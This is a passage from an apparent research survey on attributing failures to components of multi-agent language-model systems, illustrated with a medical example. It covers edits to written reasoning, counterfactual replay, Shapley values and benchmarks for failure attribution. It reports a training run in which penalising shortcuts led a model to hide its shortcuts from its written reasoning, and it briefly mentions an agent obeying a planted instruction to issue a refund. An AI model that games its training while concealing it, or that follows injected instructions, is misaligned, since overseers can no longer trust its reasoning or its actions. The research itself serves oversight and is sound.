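Xu and colleagues also corrupted the written reasoning and let the models continue from there. Accuracy stayed about the same. The question was still in the prompt, so the models could solve it afresh, which is another example of the direct path.

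Editing tests can also overstate how much a model's reasoning influences its answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read both images and text, warns that an answer may change to match edited reasoning simply because the model follows any inserted text. A changed answer shows that the text can influence the model, but the model's own reasoning may have had less influence in the original run.

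Afolabi and colleagues also describe two medical studies from 2025. In one, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy dropped substantially, which suggests that the models had relied partly on familiar patterns. In the other, Ji and colleagues tried seven kinds of hint and found no model that both performed well and handled the hints safely.

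#### Training that cleans up the explanation

Developers can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that penalized shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model. During it, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

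Training medical agents to write explanations that doctors approve of could cause the same problem. If doctors mark down any explanation that mentions a guess, the agents may learn to keep guessing without mentioning it, which would make their traces more plausible but less faithful.

### Messages made of vectors

When agents exchange vectors instead of text, researchers can still swap one message for another and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Emu (2026) did this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, using maths and science questions and two small models from the same family.

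The agent that gave the final answer received one of four things: the vectors that the sending agent had produced for this problem, vectors that the same sender had produced for a different problem, vectors that the answering agent had produced for itself with the same amount of computation, or nothing. If the vectors carry useful content about the problem, the right ones should help more than those from a different problem. The total effect then splits exactly in two:

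(right message − no message) = (other problem's message − no message) + (right message − other problem's message)

The results for the two maths tests, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Test and model | Total effect of the message | Effect of another problem's message | Extra effect of the right message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths, 4 billion parameters | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
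| School maths, 8 billion parameters | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Competition maths, 4 billion parameters | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition maths, 8 billion parameters | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the total effect is near zero because two larger effects nearly cancel. Receiving any message made the smaller model worse, but the content of the right message recovered most of that loss. In the third row, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem, so less than half of it came from the content of the right message. For the larger model on the same test, nearly all of the gain remained.

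Zhang and Emu also found that useful content doesn't have to come from another agent. On school maths problems, the smaller model did about as well with vectors it had produced itself as with the sender's.

Each test used between 40 and 100 problems per model, so many of these estimates are uncertain, and the extra effect in the last row could easily be zero. The method is more useful than the individual figures, and it would work just as well for text. If a synthesiser performs equally well with another patient's drug warning in its prompt, the designers should stop crediting the drug checker for the synthesiser's performance.

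### When a message does carry the decision

When a system is split into components, a message passed between them could determine the answer. Whether it does depends on what the next component receives and how that component produces its output.

The obvious measure is to restrict the final agent's inputs. If it receives only the specialists' messages, all its information about the patient comes through them. Designers also have to close the indirect routes by which information can reach it. In the original asthma case, the synthesiser doesn't receive the notes, but it does receive the record reader's summary, which lists the asthma, so the drug checker's warning isn't the only information that could lead it to avoid adenosine.

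Messages within one system can differ in whether they determine the answer. In Shetty and colleagues' pipeline, the answer agent only copies out the reasoner's verdict, so the design all but guarantees that the verdict determines the answer. But the reasoner can reach that verdict without relying on the extractor's bullets.

Restricting access to the notes creates a clinical risk, because if the record reader omits the asthma, no later agent can correct the omission. Designers could let a separate checking agent read the notes and raise objections, but not change the recommendation. This would preserve a way to catch omissions and make its use visible in the trace.

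A fixed rule for combining agents' outputs also makes the answer easier to trace. The panel in *Social Chain of Thought* adds up points from its agents' rankings, so anyone can change one ranking and recalculate the result. A language model that combines opinions has no fixed rule from which to calculate the effect of a change. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a final model received the outputs of five agents and chose B, the correct option. With one agent removed, it chose C, although two of the remaining four had independently chosen B.

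However, the rule guarantees only that the votes determine the result, not that the reasons printed beside a vote influenced that vote.

Some messages are mediators because the next component has no other way to get the information. The summaries in Cui and colleagues' radiotherapy system always matched the results of its modules. That match shows only consistency before an edit, a measure that made the models in *Breaking the Chain* look better than they were. But a language model could hardly guess how a treatment plan ranks against earlier ones, so the ranking very probably did come from the module. By contrast, any well-trained medical model could warn about adenosine and asthma without relying on an earlier message.

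Where guessing is possible, designers have to test by editing the messages. For the drug checker, they could take a few hundred past cases, keep the rest of the synthesiser's prompt fixed, and run it with the original warning several times to measure how much the recommendation varies by chance. Then they could delete the warning, reverse it, and swap it for another patient's. (Counterfactual replay makes the same kind of edit in a failed run to find the step at fault.) They should also include cases in which the drug checker missed a real danger, and add the missing warning by hand. A clinician reading the trace would want to make this correction, but Somov and colleagues' results suggest it's the edit most likely to have no effect.

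## How responsibility is assigned to one component

If the asthma system recommends adenosine, the hospital will want to know which component to repair. Designers who promise to trace an output to a component assume that this question has an answer. Often it does, but researchers define responsibility in several ways, and the component held responsible for a failed run can depend on the definition used.

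### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that much of the later research uses. Write τ for the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. An investigator takes a mistaken action, replaces it with a correct one, keeps everything before it and lets the later steps change in response. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

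Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

A failed run can contain several mistakes that would each, if corrected alone, have made the run succeed. The researchers treat the earliest of these as the decisive step.

In counterfactual replay, an investigator restores a run to an earlier state, changes one step and lets the system continue. Suppose the record reader left the asthma out of its summary. When the investigator adds it and reruns the later steps, the drug checker issues its warning and the synthesiser recommends verapamil. No component made an earlier mistake, so the record reader's summary is the decisive step.

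The definition leaves some doubt about how the run continues after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which suggests an ideal continuation. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same definition but has the system itself continue from the corrected step. Suppose the synthesiser has a fault of its own and would have ignored the drug checker's warning. Correcting the reader then makes the run succeed if the continuation is ideal but not if the real synthesiser carries on, so in the second case the reader's omission is no longer decisive.

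### Where the definition runs into trouble

Correcting any one of several steps may be enough to fix the output. The investigator could leave the faulty summary alone and insert the missing warning at the drug checker's step, and the synthesiser would probably still switch to verapamil. Choosing the earliest of these steps resolves the ambiguity by convention. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements makes the run succeed, so several steps can qualify, and trying more replacements can increase their number but never reduce it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks ties with fixed principles that distinguish the step that introduced an error from steps that passed it on. Under those principles, the drug checker is not responsible, because it never received the information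 about the patient's asthma.

In other runs, no single correction is enough. *DCFA* (2026) then chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. *MemTrace* (2026), which deals with errors in agents' memory, defines a decisive set instead: correcting every error in the set rescues the run, and leaving any of them uncorrected does not. (The software itself still looks for single errors.)

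Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, drop the requirement that one correction must rescue the run. They count a step as responsible if it was wrong given what came before, it was not corrected later, and it contributed to the failure. They object to the original definition because people who label failed runs usually have neither the ideal replacement action nor a way to regenerate the run. Their own definition is easier to apply, but labellers must still judge whether a step contributed to the failure.

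Philosophers have long worried about outcomes with more causes than they needed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Changing any one vote makes no difference, so a test that changes one vote at a time finds that nobody caused the victory. They propose a degree of responsibility instead:

1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this vote became critical.

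In an 11–0 vote, five other votes would have to change before any one voter could reverse the result alone, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, any of the six winning voters could already reverse the result alone, so each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1.

The same thing happens on medical panels. In the panel that reads clinical notes, at least four of five specialists must agree. If all five vote yes, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the panel reaching agreement in that round. If only four vote yes, each of the four has a degree of 1. In the experiments in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate raised the share of unanimous panels from 39.5% to 95.2%. When one judge's vote at a time was replaced with the result of an automatic check, 8 of 2,037 replacements changed the panel's decision before the debate. None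 did after it, so anyone who tested the judges one by one at that point would conclude that none of them mattered.

The hardest case in practice may be an error that one component introduces and another should have caught. Suppose the record reader makes an error, and the drug checker could have opened the notes to catch it but didn't. The earliest-step rule still selects the record reader, although a hospital might reasonably prefer to repair the checker, because it could also catch other components' mistakes. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) assigns no responsibility to an early error that the system later corrects, but this exception doesn't cover an error that the system could have corrected and didn't.

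People who read the same failed run can disagree about which steps caused the failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the steps that caused failures in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The researchers think that experts differ over how the run should have gone. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. Experts could also have missed some steps, since many of the runs were long.

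### Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's software for finding the step that caused a failure, does not need anyone to supply an ideal correction. It works like this:

1. The software treats the run as a causal model. At each step, an agent has a state (everything in its prompt), draws an action from the range of things its language model might produce, and receives a tool's result. At the end, a scoring function that the user supplies rates the outcome from 0 to 1. For the asthma case, it could return 1 if the system recommended adenosine.
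2. The user chooses a step, and the software keeps every earlier action as it was.
3. The software redraws the chosen step, giving the same model the same prompt but taking a new random draw.
4. The system continues to the end. Since later steps are random too, the software repeats this many times and records how often the outcome is bad.
5. It compares that frequency with the original run and reports a confidence interval, which is a range that allows for the limited number of repeats.

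If six of twenty reruns end badly, the estimated rate of bad outcomes is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. Twenty reruns are enough to show that the step mattered, but they give only a rough estimate of its effect.

Shah offers four other changes: forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and swapping the model from some step onward. These can reveal faults that redrawing a step misses. If the drug checker's database has no entry for asthma, the checker will pass adenosine every time, so redrawing its step shows no effect even though the checker is broken. Replacing the database's result with the missing warning would expose the fault.

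#### Why a harmless early step seems to matter

Redrawing a step also redraws every random step after it. Suppose the exact wording of the retriever's search makes no difference, the diagnosing agent chooses adenosine 30% of the time, and the synthesiser copies that choice. In the original run, the diagnosing agent chose adenosine.

| Step redrawn | Steps that run again | Bad outcomes in the reruns | Apparent effect |
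| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retriever's search | All three | 30% | 70 points |
| Diagnosing agent's choice | Diagnosing agent and synthesiser | 30% | 70 points |
| Synthesiser's text | Synthesiser only | 100% | 0 points |

Redrawing the search also gives the diagnosing agent another chance, which is the only reason the search appears to matter as much as the diagnosis. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which here is the diagnosing agent's choice, and calls it the point of commitment, the last point at which deciding again could still have rescued the run.

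This rule and the earliest-step definition agree in Shah's example of the customer-service agent that obeys a planted instruction, because the decision to refund was both the first mistake and the last chance to avoid the loss. They disagree when one component introduces an error that a later one sometimes catches. If the record reader omits the asthma and a checker with access to the notes happens to miss the omission, the reader is responsible under the earliest-step definition and the checker is responsible under Shah's rule. The earliest-step definition is therefore more useful for finding where the error began, and Shah's rule for finding where the system could last have stopped it.

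The result of Shah's rule also depends on the number of reruns. If the synthesiser spontaneously writes "verapamil" in 1% of reruns, twenty reruns will probably show no effect. Several thousand would show a tiny effect distinguishable from zero, and the rule would then shift responsibility to the synthesiser. An investigator could avoid this by also requiring a minimum effect size.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which adopts Shah's five operations, distinguishes a step's direct effect from its total effect. A step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect if it changes what a later agent decides. Shah's redraws measure total effects. Isolating the direct effect would require the later steps to repeat the same random draws, which is difficult once their prompts have changed. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason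 to doubt replay in general. Changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and the way agents coordinate, so the conclusion can vary from one replay to the next.

Replay also needs tools that are safe to run again. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools because a real one might issue a second refund or, in a hospital, a second prescription.

### Two errors that had to coincide

In the following example, the patient is harmed only if two components both err. In the original run, the guideline retriever missed a passage warning against adenosine in asthma, and the drug checker, which looks up adenosine separately, also failed to flag it. If either had worked, the patient would have received verapamil. When their outputs are redrawn, each component errs with probability 0.3, independently of the other.

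The calculation needs the probability of harm for every combination of steps that the investigator could keep as they happened, with the rest redrawn.

| Errors kept as they happened | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Retriever's only | 0.3 |
| Checker's only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

The total effect of the two errors is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

Now redraw one step and keep the other error in place:

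- Effect of the retriever's error: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- Effect of the checker's error: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- Sum: 1.4

The sum exceeds the total effect because the harm needed both errors, so each calculation attributes to one error harm that also depended on the other. Measuring each error while the other step is redrawn gives an effect of 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 per error, and the sum of 0.42 is well below the total effect.

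Shapley values divide the effect among the contributors by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join, which for two errors means two orders.

- The retriever's error joins first: 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21
- The retriever's error joins after the checker's: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- Average: (0.21 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.455

The checker's figures are the same, so its Shapley value is also 0.455, and the two values sum to 0.91. Shah tested the software on an artificial model with this structure plus a third, irrelevant step. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about 0 for the third step, and the estimates summed to 0.909.

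In general, write v(S) for the probability of harm when the software keeps the steps in the set S as they happened and redraws the others. With n steps, the Shapley value of step i is the sum, over every set S that does not contain i, of

[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of steps in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the steps in S come before i.

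The figures of 0.7 assume that the investigator can redraw the retriever's output while holding the checker's error fixed. In an ordinary replay, the checker runs after the retriever and is redrawn with it, so the retriever's apparent effect is 0.91 and the checker's is 0.7. With enough reruns, both effects can be distinguished from zero, and Shah's rule selects the checker because it comes later. The earliest-step definition selects the retriever, since finding the warning would have prevented the harm. Shapley values divide the responsibility equally. The three methods give different answers from the same probabilities, without any arithmetical mistake.

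Shapley values also divide responsibility between two errors when either alone would have caused the harm. Suppose the synthesiser recommends adenosine if either of two specialists does, and both wrongly did. If each errs independently with probability 0.3 when redrawn, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 with both redrawn and 1 with either error kept. Redrawing only one specialist has no effect, because the other's error still causes the harm. Each specialist's Shapley value is (0.49 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.245, and the two values sum to the total effect of 0.49.

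### Credit for answers that are right

A useful medical system is right most of the time, and a doctor may want to know which component contributed most to a correct diagnosis. Designers usually remove one component at a time and measure how much worse the system performs. This shows a component's average contribution over many patients, but not its contribution to a particular diagnosis.

*HeartAgent* (2026) reports such an experiment on a cardiology system. Removing the generalist agent that examines the case lowered the system's top-three diagnostic accuracy by 9.5% on average, and removing the specialist reviewer lowered it by 4.9%. Removing the curated knowledge base lowered accuracy as much as removing the generalist did, but it lowered the explanation score more, by 18.4% compared with 12.3%.

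Removing a component to measure its contribution can be misleading when components depend on one another. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a system that questions a simulated patient, removing any agent from the full system lowered accuracy, but three of the agents had each reduced accuracy by one to two points when the designers added them alone. Such an agent looks useful or harmful depending on which others are present. Shapley values account for this by averaging an agent's effect over the possible combinations of other agents.

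Removing an agent also changes what later agents receive. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows mathematically that this can bias the credit an agent gets if its messages reach a later agent. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* rejects removal because removing an agent puts the system in situations it never normally meets. For example, a synthesiser built to read four messages may do badly with three just because one is missing. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* makes a smaller change by blocking the message from one agent to another, leaving both agents in place, and rerunning the system.

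For debating panels, *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) describes the full procedure of repeating the debate from the start without one agent. It also proposes a version that needs less computation, which asks the remaining agents to disregard that agent's answers and update their own. But the remaining agents have already read those answers, and the discussion still contains earlier answers that were influenced by them.

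Some measures of credit involve no intervention. *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* calculates a "decisiveness score" for each specialist role in its panel by dividing the number of times the role changed its vote to match the final consensus by the number of times it appeared. This score is closer to a measure of persuadability than of influence, because a cardiologist who held the right view throughout and persuaded everyone else would score zero, while the specialists who gave way would score points.

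#### Credit built into the system

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMa*, describe a cancer system that calculates each agent's share of a prediction as part of making it. Each agent sees only part of the patient's record. For patients with liver cancer, one receives the MRI findings, another the tumour classes used in transplant decisions, another the scores for general condition and liver function, and another the laboratory data. Each agent turns its data into numbers, adjusts them using the average of the other agents' numbers, and produces a score for every possible treatment. For each patient and treatment, the system gives the agents weights that sum to 1, and the prediction is the weighted sum of their scores.

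The weights come from training on patients whose correct treatment is known. For each agent, the software measures how much the prediction error grows without that agent. It also calculates a Shapley-style target by adding the agent to different groups of the others and averaging the improvement. Training gives more weight to agents that reduce the error. With four agents there are only sixteen possible combinations, so the software can try them all.

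This design avoids one problem with written explanations, because the weights are part of the calculation that produces the answer. With one of the underlying language models, the learned weights also improved accuracy on liver-cancer treatment, from 68.3% with equal weights to 79.5%. However, the whole dataset had 116 patients, and only a quarter of them were used for testing.

A weight is harder to interpret for a single patient. Calculating the Shapley targets requires the correct answer, which isn't known for a new patient, so that patient's weights are only learned estimates of each agent's credit. The software also sets negative contributions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so a low weight could mean either that an agent added nothing or that it would have made the prediction worse. And since the agents exchange numbers before the weighting, part of the laboratory agent's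 weight may reflect information it received from the MRI agent. Wu, Fan and colleagues offer one case as evidence that the weights make clinical sense. In that case, clinical tests and treatment history received more weight than the patient's basic profile, which is encouraging but limited support.

### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

Shapley values have a good reputation because they follow from a few reasonable requirements, or axioms. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate the result for agents that act together over time. Shapley values are the only way of assigning blame that meets all of these conditions:

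- The agents' blame adds up to the total loss.
- Two agents that make the same difference to every group of the others get the same blame.
- An agent's blame depends only on the differences it makes, and never falls when those differences grow.

An agent that never makes a difference also gets no blame. Together, these properties rule out the double counting in the example with the retriever and the checker.

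Shapley values don't guarantee that an agent gets less blame for behaving better. In one simulation, two agents steered the same vehicle around a grid, and one could override the other but incurred a penalty for doing so. That agent did best when it had an accurate model of its partner, but this was not when its Shapley blame was lowest. The same study proves that no method can provide this guarantee while also making the blame add up to the total loss, treating equal contributors equally and assigning no blame to agents that contribute nothing.

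#### The choice of baseline

A Shapley value measures a component's contribution relative to a baseline, but the Shapley axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Shah compares an action with a new one sampled from the same model. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare an agent's behavior with the best it could have done. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) replaces absent agents with a fixed substitute.

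*MedCoAct* (2025) describes a medical system with a doctor agent and a pharmacist agent, and reports figures from replacing each with plain document retrieval.

| Doctor's task | Pharmacist's task | Correct prescriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Agent | 67.58% |
| Agent | Plain retrieval | 66.43% |
| Plain retrieval | Agent | 65.91% |
| Plain retrieval | Plain retrieval | 63.69% |

The designers did not calculate Shapley values, but they can be calculated from the table. The doctor agent adds 2.74 points if it joins first and 1.67 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, about 2.2 points. The pharmacist agent's is about 1.7. Together they account for the 3.89 points by which the full system beats plain retrieval. If the baseline were instead a system that prescribed nothing, and so got nothing right, the same two agents would be credited with 67.58 points in total,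 and a vendor could truthfully quote either result.

The baseline can also change which agent looks most important. *Agents that Matter* (2026) calculates Shapley values for three kinds of change: removing an agent, replacing the model behind it, and improving its instructions. Removing an agent did harm in 91% of the cases tested, and removing the central orchestrator did a great deal of harm in systems that had one. But most agents could run on a different language model with little change in success, and the agents most critical to performance weren't necessarily those with the most room for improvement. A hospital deciding what to repair probably cares most about improvement, which a removal experiment doesn't measure.

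#### The number of reruns

The number of combinations doubles with every step. The asthma system's five components have 32 combinations, so rerunning each one twenty times takes 640 runs for one patient. A run with twenty steps has more than a million combinations. Shah's software therefore samples some of the possible orders and stops at a set limit, so the values are estimates with confidence intervals. This analysis may be practical after a serious injury, but hardly for every recommendation a doctor reads.

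#### Responsibility without fault

None of these methods establishes whether a component behaved properly. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame with the example of a doctor who kills a patient with a drug, not knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor may be fully responsible in the causal sense but perhaps not to blame. In their account, blame depends on what the doctor knew or, in a legal argument, should have known.

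A software component can be judged by what it received and what its designers told it to do. Suppose the drug checker approves adenosine for a patient with asthma after receiving a summary that omits the asthma. The checker did its job if its instructions were to check drugs against the summary, but not if they were to check drugs against the patient's full record. Inserting the missing warning corrects the outcome in both cases, so an investigator has to read the instructions to tell whether the checker failed.

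## How accurately failures are located in practice

Someone has to read the trace of a failed run to find the error, even when the trace is complete. Zhang and colleagues had three experts look for the decisive step (the earliest one whose correction alone would have made the run succeed) in 184 failed runs. This took the experts 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Researchers would like a language model, which they call a judge, to read the record of a failed run and name the agent and the step at fault.

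### Naming the agent and naming the step

The 184 failures make up Who&When, the collection that started this line of research. They come from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The tasks were general questions that required searching the web and working with files.

The researchers tested GPT-4o as a judge in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it marked as wrong. In the third, it selected the half of the log where it placed the mistake, then repeated this on that half until one step remained. The table averages the results over both types of system, and over tests where the judge was and wasn't given the right answer to the original question.

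| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

People often quote 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps together, but no single method achieved both.

The agent responsible for a failure is easier to identify than the faulty step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. Magentic-One has five agents, while its failed runs average about 52 steps. A judge can also name the right agent by luck if it picks the wrong step but the same agent took it. On runs of 93 steps or more, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in identifying the step. When the researchers accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, the whole-log method was right in 43% of Magentic-One's failures, which would at least give an engineer a place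 to start reading.

The judges were more accurate over many failures than on single ones. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One. A hospital might therefore be able to use a judge to decide which component to repair first, even if the judge is often wrong about individual patients.

### Training a judge

A developer can also train a model specifically to be a judge, but that takes far more labelled failures than experts can supply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, produce the labels automatically, in two ways:

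- For a failed run, an analyser model that knows the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the software replays the rest. If the run still fails, the analyser moves on to the next step. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive step.
- For a successful run, the software corrupts a randomly chosen step. If the run now fails, that step gets the label.

This gave them more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists the model's results on Who&When alongside other published results. On the algorithm-assembled systems, the model named the right step in 42.9% of failures when it had the right answer to the question, and in 37.3% when it didn't. On Magentic-One's longer runs, it named the right step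 in 20.7%. Feeding the model's diagnoses back to existing multi-agent systems improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%.

### What a fuller trace adds

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing inputs alone prevent a reliable diagnosis in at least 21% of the dataset's failures. Their collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from a coding agent, a system that assembles its own teams, and Magentic-One. It includes every prompt, the history each component could see, the tool results and the system's design.

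They also define the step at fault differently, as the point at which failure became inevitable, given each component's job. If a component was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it, they hold that component responsible. Unlike the earliest-step rule, this definition would put a drug checker at fault for missing the record reader's omission if catching it was part of the checker's job.

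The following results are for a judge that could search through the trace and knew the right answer to the task.

| What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and a system it could rerun | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The inputs to each component made the most difference. An investigator using a log like CardioAgent's, which omits tool inputs and retrieved passages, would locate failures with accuracy closer to the first row than to the second.

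Being able to rerun the system improved accuracy by only three percentage points, or about six more failures out of 220. The judge used the trace to pick out steps that might have caused the failure, then tested those steps by replay. Replay could rule out a wrongly suspected step, but it couldn't help much if the judge hadn't picked out the step that caused the failure.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the judge located 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or false assumption may do no visible damage until much later. The record reader's omission is such a mistake, since every later message is consistent with a patient who doesn't have asthma.

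### Rules that score well without reading the run

In October 2026, two papers argued that a judge can score well on some of these tests without diagnosing anything.

Naagarajan and Streif tried always naming the last step as the point of failure in failed runs by agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. This rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs, and it was more accurate than every judge they tested on those sets, including GPT-4o.

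The rule does well because of how the failures were labeled. Most of these agents failed by giving up. An agent that stops without changing a customer's booking could have changed it at any point before stopping, so no step made the failure unavoidable. But each failure in the test must have a label, and by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. When the researchers checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 (11.1%) contained a step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. On 38 failures that did contain such a step, the best fixed-position rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

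The convention also made some judges look worse than they were. One open model's accuracy on the second set rose from 41% to 85% once its prompt specified that giving up counted as the decisive step. Before that, it had apparently been looking for an earlier cause, which most people would want a diagnosis to identify.

The range of 67% to 96% comes from only three sets within one collection. On two other sets in that collection, the same rule scored 15% and 41%. On Who&When, the best simple position rule scored only 16% on the algorithm-assembled systems and 12% on Magentic-One.

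Even so, the original Who&When judges compare badly with such rules. Their best step accuracy was about 9% on Magentic-One and about 25% on the assembled systems, where always naming the second step gets 26%. The trained AgenTracer model clearly beats the rules on the assembled systems, but its lead on Magentic-One could be due to chance. Of the ten published results on Who&When the researchers examined, six held up.

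### Cues left by injected errors

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examine three newer collections and find a different problem. Natural failures take a long time to collect and label. Injecting an error into a run is quicker because the right answer is known from the start, but the injection can leave marks unrelated to the error.

Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, adds an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to make it go wrong, then lets the run continue. For one of the systems, an agent that plays a text game, the steps after the injection contain no written reasoning, so in 310 of 311 runs the erroneous step is the last one with written reasoning.

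The wording also reveals the error. In one run, the agent is looking for a cellphone, picks up a CD and argues that the two are functionally the same kind of small device. A simple word-frequency classifier scored each step without seeing the task or any other step, and it found the error in all 311 runs. It found 95% of the errors in another system whose reasoning continued after the injection. GPT-4.1 read whole runs of the text game and found 58.8% of the errors.

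Xu and Gao then tested whether judges rely on the point where the reasoning stops. Judges trained on labels from the text game scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers added ordinary, task-related reasoning to the steps after the error, without moving the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9 points.

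The other two collections also have weaknesses. AFTraj mixes injected and natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that was given one turn at a time each got 82 of 163 right. The classifier matched GPT-4.1 only because it did better on the injected errors (66% to 48%), and it did much worse on the natural ones (20% to 55%). On Aegis, where several agents can be at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

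This criticism is strongest against judges trained on injected errors and tested on other injected errors. The failures in Who&When and TraceElephant arose without injection, so they can't contain cues left by it. AgenTracer's training data includes injected faults, and its model may have learned some cues from them, but those cues would not explain its good results on Who&When. For judges without special training, the low scores on the text game probably reflect real attempts at diagnosis.

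### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether. They score a diagnosis by whether acting on it rescues the run.

Their tests use a simulated back office of an online shop, in which a single agent pays refunds, handles product recalls and records damaged stock. Software compares the shop's final records with the correct ones, so success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The test works as follows:

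1. A model reads a whole failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why.
2. It names one step and one replacement action.
3. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the replacement.
4. The original agent continues from there by itself, five times.
5. For comparison, the software also restarts the run five times from the same step with the agent's original action. This is the placebo.

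The placebo is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They call the difference between the two success rates causal repair:

ρ(t, a′) = [Y₁(t, a′) + … + Yₖ(t, a′)] ÷ k − [Y₁(t, aₜ) + … + Yₖ(t, aₜ)] ÷ k

Here t is the chosen step, aₜ the original action, a′ its replacement, and k the number of continuations, which is five. Each Y is 1 if its continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.

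In one failed run, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, but its e-mail lacked required content. Seven of the thirteen models that diagnosed this run rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded. One of the five placebo continuations also succeeded, so the causal repair was 5/5 − 1/5, or +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, but three of the five placebo continuations did, so it scored −60. Without the placebo, it would have scored zero, which would not have shown that the change did harm.

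#### The results for thirteen models

The researchers kept only persistent failures, in which the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and, in a separate check, succeeded in at most one of five unaided restarts. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. No difference among the 78 pairs of models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't establish a ranking. The conditions also weren't quite equal, because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Haiku scored 47.4 at that setting.

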